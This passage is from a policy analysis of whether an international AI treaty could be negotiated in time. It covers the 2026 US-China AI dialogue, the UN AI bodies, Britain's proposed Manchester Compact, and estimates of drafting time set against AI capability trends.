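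Talks resumed in 2026 under President Donald Trump. American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, on 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts they published.

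| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the dialogue to systems more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference does little harm in a statement about exchanging views, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty, because the drafters would have to define which systems the limits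 covered.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan involved no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

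Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

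Neither account mentions a separate session of the new dialogue, a joint text on AI or a date for another round. The leaders discussed AI in November, so the two governments could say the promised exchange took place. It is unclear whether officials also met to compare testing methods, as Bessent had expected. The only reported result is the principle on military decisions, which only the American side has described as agreed.

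The principle goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. For example, a general who approves a day's targets from a computer-generated list is involved in the operation, even if nobody checks the individual targets. This vagueness helps explain how the United States could announce the principle on 20 November while opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, since a rule about launching major operations can still allow a single drone to select its own targets.

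American policy also gives little sign that limits on AI are coming soon. In September Trump expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days earlier, and Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with these views has little reason to hurry negotiations, as Fearon's model would predict for a state that loses nothing by waiting. Xi's public statements are more favourable to coordination, but China is behind and so has more to gain from limits on the leading country.

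The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. Like the nuclear accident convention of 1986, it would require governments to share warnings without giving up any technology, so the two sides could probably turn it into a formal agreement fairly quickly. But such a channel does not necessarily lead to limits. Washington and Moscow agreed on their nuclear hotline on 20 June 1963. The talks that produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty opened less than a month later, but the first agreements limiting missiles took almost nine years.

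### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The UN has moved quickly to create AI institutions that cannot make binding rules. In September 2024 its members called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly set up both by resolution in August 2025, eleven months later. The panel has 40 experts and is to publish a yearly report that summarises the evidence without recommending policies. The resolution scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. It limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

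These bodies could still provide useful groundwork, as the scientists who developed the seismic network did for the nuclear test ban. The AI panel could help governments agree on what a dangerous capability is or how to measure it. But it currently has no mandate to design a verification system, and it does not cover military uses, which raise some of the questions the United States and China would find hardest.

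Britain made a newer proposal on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States, China and Russia are all G20 members, so the talks would include more of the decisive states than the Council of Europe's did. But G20 declarations are not binding, and the group works by consensus, so the compact would need the support of the American president, who rejected global AI rules eleven days before Burnham's announcement. The compact would most likely be a declaration of principles, like the one that preceded the Outer Space Treaty.

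### The closest parallel to superpower-led drafting

The US–China dialogue most resembles the talks between Washington and Moscow that produced treaties quickly. Only two governments have to agree, they can talk in private, and a treaty limiting the most capable AI would achieve little if either stayed out. The talks on autonomous weapons and on the Council of Europe convention have both been broad and multilateral, although large powers have strongly influenced what they could produce.

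The AI talks resemble an early stage of treaty negotiations, before drafting begins. The September 2026 texts contain only a promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. Nixon and Brezhnev promised more than that on environmental warfare and chemical weapons in 1974, and only one of those two promises led to a joint draft.

Washington and Moscow could also take a finished text to the Geneva committee they co-chaired. The United States and China have no comparable forum for AI. If they took a joint draft to the CCW, Russia or any other party could block it. At the G20 they could get a declaration, but they would need another body to turn it into a treaty.

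No US–Chinese draft text on limiting AI is known to exist. Neither government has submitted one to an international body or said that its officials are writing one. The talks since May 2024 therefore count as preparation, not as drafting time. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

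## Whether an AI treaty could be drafted in time

The United States and China have not drafted an AI treaty, so estimates of how long one would take have to come from other negotiations. In 2023, Guest made the most detailed early estimate, for an agreement under which the United States, its allies and China would regulate the training of powerful AI models and check each other's compliance. Guest expected governments to sign it about four years after political elites and the public became alarmed about extreme risks from AI, with a 90 per cent chance that it would take between two and eight years.

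### Guest's estimate

Guest started from the average negotiating times of five groups of past agreements and gave each group a weight.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements to cover each main category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
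| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2, or about 4.5 years. Guest reduced this to four years, mainly because frightened governments would hurry.

The safeguards group does not measure treaty drafting. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must also conclude a safeguards agreement, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites. Guest counted the time from when a country joined the treaty to when its safeguards agreement took effect. These agreements mostly follow a standard text, so the nine years reflect how slowly governments accepted inspections. Without this group, the remaining weights add up to 80 per cent and the average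 falls to (4.54 − 1.88) / 0.8, or about 3.3 years.

The safeguards record is more relevant to what happens after signature. Guest put a 70 per cent chance on an AI agreement being in force, or mostly followed, within six months of signature, because alarmed governments would want to act at once. This estimate looks optimistic, since rich countries took nine years on average to bring a mostly standard inspection agreement into force.

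Guest's groups also overlap, because the security agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones, and these two groups together carry half the weight. All five groups contain only agreements that governments concluded, so the four-year figure applies only to talks that would eventually succeed. Guest allowed for failure separately, giving a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what they wanted and a 70 per cent chance that they would then open serious talks with China. The chance of both is about 40 per cent, assuming that the alarm has already happened and campaigners are pushing hard for an agreement.

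Guest did not combine these numbers. Guest had in mind a roughly lognormal distribution, in which long delays lie further from the median than short ones. With a median of four years and a range of two to eight, the chance of signature within three years of the alarm is about 25 per cent if serious talks take place. Multiplying this by the 40 per cent chance of serious talks gives an overall chance of about 10 per cent. The overall chance within four years is about 20 per cent.

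Nobody seems to have published a more detailed estimate since. Later work has focused on what an agreement should contain. The fullest example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a complete draft treaty. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

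### How far AI might advance during a negotiation

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

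If that pace continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over a negotiation of m months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a slower trend between 2019 and 2025 of a little less than two doublings a year, or roughly one every seven months.

| Length of negotiation | Example | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
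| 6 months | Outer Space Treaty | about 3-fold | under 2-fold |
| 16 months | Environmental Modification Convention | about 20-fold | about 5-fold |
| Just under 21 months | Seabed Treaty | over 50-fold | about 8-fold |
| 4 years | Guest's central estimate | about 10,000-fold | over 100-fold |

If models can handle 27-hour tasks when talks open, then at the faster rate they would handle two-week tasks after six months. By the end of a negotiation as long as the Seabed Treaty's, they would handle tasks of about eight working months, and after four years, tasks that take about 140 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested anything close to that, and a result this large is mainly a reason not to extrapolate the trend for long.

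The extrapolation is weak even over shorter periods. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

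Time horizons based on AI companies' internal results look much shorter than those based on the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work, with a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Extrapolating the benchmark results gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Some critics replied that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be well ahead of both companies.

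Measurement error affects the level of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Over 21 months, though, a 10 per cent error in the doubling time would mean growth of anywhere from about 40-fold to about 80-fold.

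Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence, but outsiders cannot check the findings well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

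### Forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades, partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and expected AI with the full range of human abilities three to six years later.

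The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their forecasts for AI that meets a much higher standard than minimal AGI. The AI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier.

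The panel may be underestimating near-term progress. Its experts expected the best model to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, but METR had measured a model's horizon at just over three hours before the survey closed. Still, faster progress on software tasks does not show that AI will soon outperform lawyers, managers and all other knowledge workers.

If governments tabled a draft in December 2026, they would finish by June 2027 at the pace of the Outer Space Treaty, by September 2028 at the pace of the Seabed Treaty and in mid-2039 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only at the Outer Space Treaty's pace would they finish before Legg's date. If the panel's medians are right, even the pace of the Law of the Sea Convention, which took 21 years from the opening of the conference to entry into force, would be fast enough, with the AI treaty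 entering into force in late 2047.

A treaty to prevent dangerous AI systems would have to take effect before anyone trained one, and someone could do that well before AI outperforms people in every profession. Scher and colleagues want limits in place before AI can automate AI research. Their draft restricts training but lets people keep using existing models. If a company had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control who ran it and for what. That would require more intrusive rules, so delay could make the treaty harder to write.

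### The case for a fast treaty

One argument for using the fast treaties as a guide is that only a few states would be decisive. Scher and colleagues point out that most advanced AI development happens in the United States and China, and expect that a coalition led by both could persuade nearly all other countries to join. Space was similar in 1966, when the United States and the Soviet Union were the two leading powers.

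This lead may not last long, however. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other countries also control parts of the supply chain. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories make all the main processor components for advanced AI chips. TSMC, which makes many of them, is Taiwanese, and ASML, which supplies key machines, is Dutch. Having so few factories would make inspection easier, but it would also give Taiwan and the Netherlands bargaining power.

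Alarm could speed up the talks by making delay more painful. In Fearon's model, this shortens a dispute as long as both sides suffer from waiting. Scher adds that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, differs from a nuclear weapon because a country that built a superintelligence it could not control would endanger itself too. If both governments believed this, neither would want to build it first, and the treaty, like those of the 1960s and 1970s, would ban something neither power wanted.

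But governments have to believe it. Both governments treat superintelligence as a prize that would give the winner an unmatched advantage, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. Even a disaster might not change their view. The paper compares the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, and concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it hurts all the major powers equally, the experts are trusted and suitable institutions already exist. Crises with disputed origins or an obvious culprit are less likely to do so. If an AI system built by a company in one country caused a disaster, other governments could easily blame that country.

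Fear could even slow the drafting. Guest thought officials determined to reduce the risk might take longer over an agreement so they could first learn which measures worked.

Some supporters also argue that governments need a clear shared goal more than exact wording. They say governments could agree that nobody may build superintelligence until it is safe, then settle the definitions and limits during the talks or update them afterwards. The nuclear powers shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war and pursued it through a long series of treaties, none of which solved the whole problem.

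But governments that share a goal can still fail to agree on how to reach it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed ridding the world of nuclear weapons. The United States wanted international control first, the Soviet Union wanted American weapons destroyed first, and they never agreed. Governments also wanted a chemical weapons ban for years while they disagreed about inspections. A shared goal helps most when governments already agree on how to check compliance, as the United States and Russia largely did before the New START talks.

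### The case for a slow treaty

The fast treaties mostly banned things that neither superpower wanted, whereas companies and governments want better AI and are already making money from it. Scher compares the market for the gases restricted by the Montreal Protocol, about $10 billion, with the stock market value of the chipmaker Nvidia, $4 trillion in August 2025. The comparison is uneven, because a company's stock market value reflects many years of expected profits. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is thirty times larger than the market for those gases, which would still make it much harder to restrict.

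The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI models, but it would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the upper limit. Companies could therefore not legally repeat work they had already done, so the limits are not purely preventive and resemble the chemical weapons ban much more than the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Supporters argue that a treaty could leave current AI alone and stop only the next step, which nobody profits from yet. Negotiators could set the limits higher, but the draft's limits are low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

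AI companies would also have more reason to resist a treaty than the chemical industry had. Nerve gas was not part of a normal chemical company's business, so the industry had little to lose from a ban. For an AI company, the next model is usually the product it most wants to sell. Wilkinson and colleagues add that companies hold most of the information on what their systems can do and how they fail, so governments would need their help to write the rules.

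Verification is likely to take the most work. Under the draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move to a monitored facility. Inspectors would trace existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and check what their owners used them for. A ban on some kinds of AI research would require interviews with researchers and auditors inside certain organisations. Scher calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points and says methods of checking how chips are used are still at an early stage.

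The draft's rule on challenge inspections shows how much governments would still have to negotiate. The rule follows the Chemical Weapons Convention in outline, but an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If the consensus must include the country under suspicion, either power could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union insisted on a similar right to block inspections in the chemical weapons talks until 1987. Under the AI draft, the two powers would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other, which would reduce the problem but not solve it.

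Supporters have a good reply on large data centres, because governments can monitor them partly from a distance. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town and needs power lines visible in satellite images. Guest also thought that a limit on computing power would be easier to define than a limit on software. These points make a limited agreement on the largest sites more realistic, but they help less with small groups of chips or with research.

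Which earlier treaties are the best guide depends mostly on what governments try to include.

| Possible AI treaty | Closest earlier treaty | Drafting time |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to report serious AI accidents | Nuclear accident notification | 2 months |
| A ban on military uses that neither power values | Seabed, Environmental Modification | 16 to 21 months |
| Limits on the largest data centres, checked mainly from a distance | SALT II | 6½ years |
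| Inspected limits on private AI companies and research | START I, Chemical Weapons Convention | 9 to 12½ years |

These matches are rough, and a government that feared for its survival might move much faster than those that negotiated START I. But most proposals to stop superintelligence belong in the last row, so the time it took to draft the Outer Space Treaty is a poor guide to how long they would take.

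### Preparing the text before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments could adopt quickly after an AI crisis. States would settle the scope, main duties and general approach to compliance in advance, then choose modules to suit the emergency. Existing organisations would be ready to carry out the agreement. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which cuts the use of a group of climate-warming gases. An American-led draft was ready years before other governments supported the idea.

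The test ban of 1963 also supports the proposal, since negotiators finished it in ten days using a draft from the year before. In both cases, though, governments still disagreed for some time after a text existed. A prepared draft saves the weeks or months that lawyers need to write one, and it can show governments that a workable treaty is possible. It saves bargaining time only if the governments whose agreement is needed have helped to write it and accept its main terms. The United States and China have not done this with the 2025 draft on superintelligence.

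The countries would also have to negotiate in advance over some of the questions that now divide them. China resists giving outsiders access to the details of its models, according to the Chatham House paper, and the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies. Preparation may therefore be most useful for technical annexes, such as standard definitions and methods of counting chips, which experts can work on before governments agree on limits.

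### Starting with two states

The 2025 draft would put the United States and China in charge first and add other countries later. Only the Executive Council could amend the treaty, so as few as two governments could agree on a change. This should save time, but Guest doubted that China would accept an agreement that left out close American allies able to build advanced AI, such as Britain. Guest thought the most workable route was probably for the United States and its allies to agree informally first, then negotiate a treaty with China. That adds a step, and Guest preferred direct talks between the two powers if the allies proved hard to coordinate.

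Other governments might object more strongly than they did to the Outer Space Treaty. The draft would allow parties to use sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force against any country developing superintelligence, including those that never joined. Governments with no AI industry would still care who could authorise an attack and on what evidence. The Seabed Treaty required far less of other governments, yet the superpowers spent fourteen months revising their joint text.

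### Agreeing in stages or for a fixed period

Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their full treaty in six stages, which they call hypothetical:

1. The two powers issue a declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on vital services, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communications, share confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance.
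3. They negotiate limits on training and research and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world develops it under continuing safeguards.

The US–China dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 cover a small part of the first two stages. Working in stages lets governments act before they are ready to accept limits, and the tests in the third stage could provide the kind of groundwork that made New START quick to draft. But the first two stages would not limit what anyone may train. If the first stage began now and each of the first three took only one year, the full agreement would take effect at the end of 2029 at the earliest.

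A fixed end date might shorten the talks, as temporary agreements have on average taken half as long to negotiate as permanent ones. The 2025 draft has no end date, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. Finke's aim was to get those conditions right, not to speed up negotiations, but postponing that decision would leave governments with one less difficult subject to settle before signing.

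An end date also has drawbacks. Finke warns that companies could use the wait to prepare for a rush when the limits expire, and that everyone with an interest in the decision would have a date to aim their lobbying at. Even a short agreement on AI may be a larger concession than it sounds. At the rate METR reported, a two-year halt would mean giving up about a 100-fold increase in the time horizon, so the leading country might bargain as hard over two years as governments once did over much longer periods.

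### Leaving the details for later

Governments can start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and a procedure for adding specific rules. They did this to protect the ozone layer, and agreed on the first limits two and a half years after the general convention. Climate change took much longer. Governments wrote the UN's climate convention in about fifteen months and adopted it in May 1992, but they didn't agree on the first binding targets for cutting emissions until 1997, and those took effect in 2005. A framework on AI could be ready fairly quickly, but it would do little to restrain anyone until governments added specific rules.

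Negotiators of an AI treaty have a particular reason to keep technical limits out of the main text, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. Suppose negotiators set a limit of 10²⁴ operations at the start of talks and take as long as those on the Seabed Treaty. At that rate, by the time they finish, a company could stay within the limit and train a model as capable as one that would have needed more than six times the limit when talks began. The 2025 draft deals with this by letting a technical body change definitions and thresholds unless the Executive Council objects.

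Governments can also shorten the wait after adoption by applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. Governments applied GATT, the 1947 world trade agreement, provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it. After promising in September 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally for a month until it formally became a party. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four and a half years to enter into force, so provisional application of a treaty like it could save more time than faster drafting of any of the three quick treaties.

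Governments can act soonest on treaty duties that they can carry out under their existing laws. An American president could probably start exchanging information about government AI projects soon after signing a treaty. Congress would probably have to pass new laws before the United States could ban large training runs by private companies or punish researchers for forbidden work.
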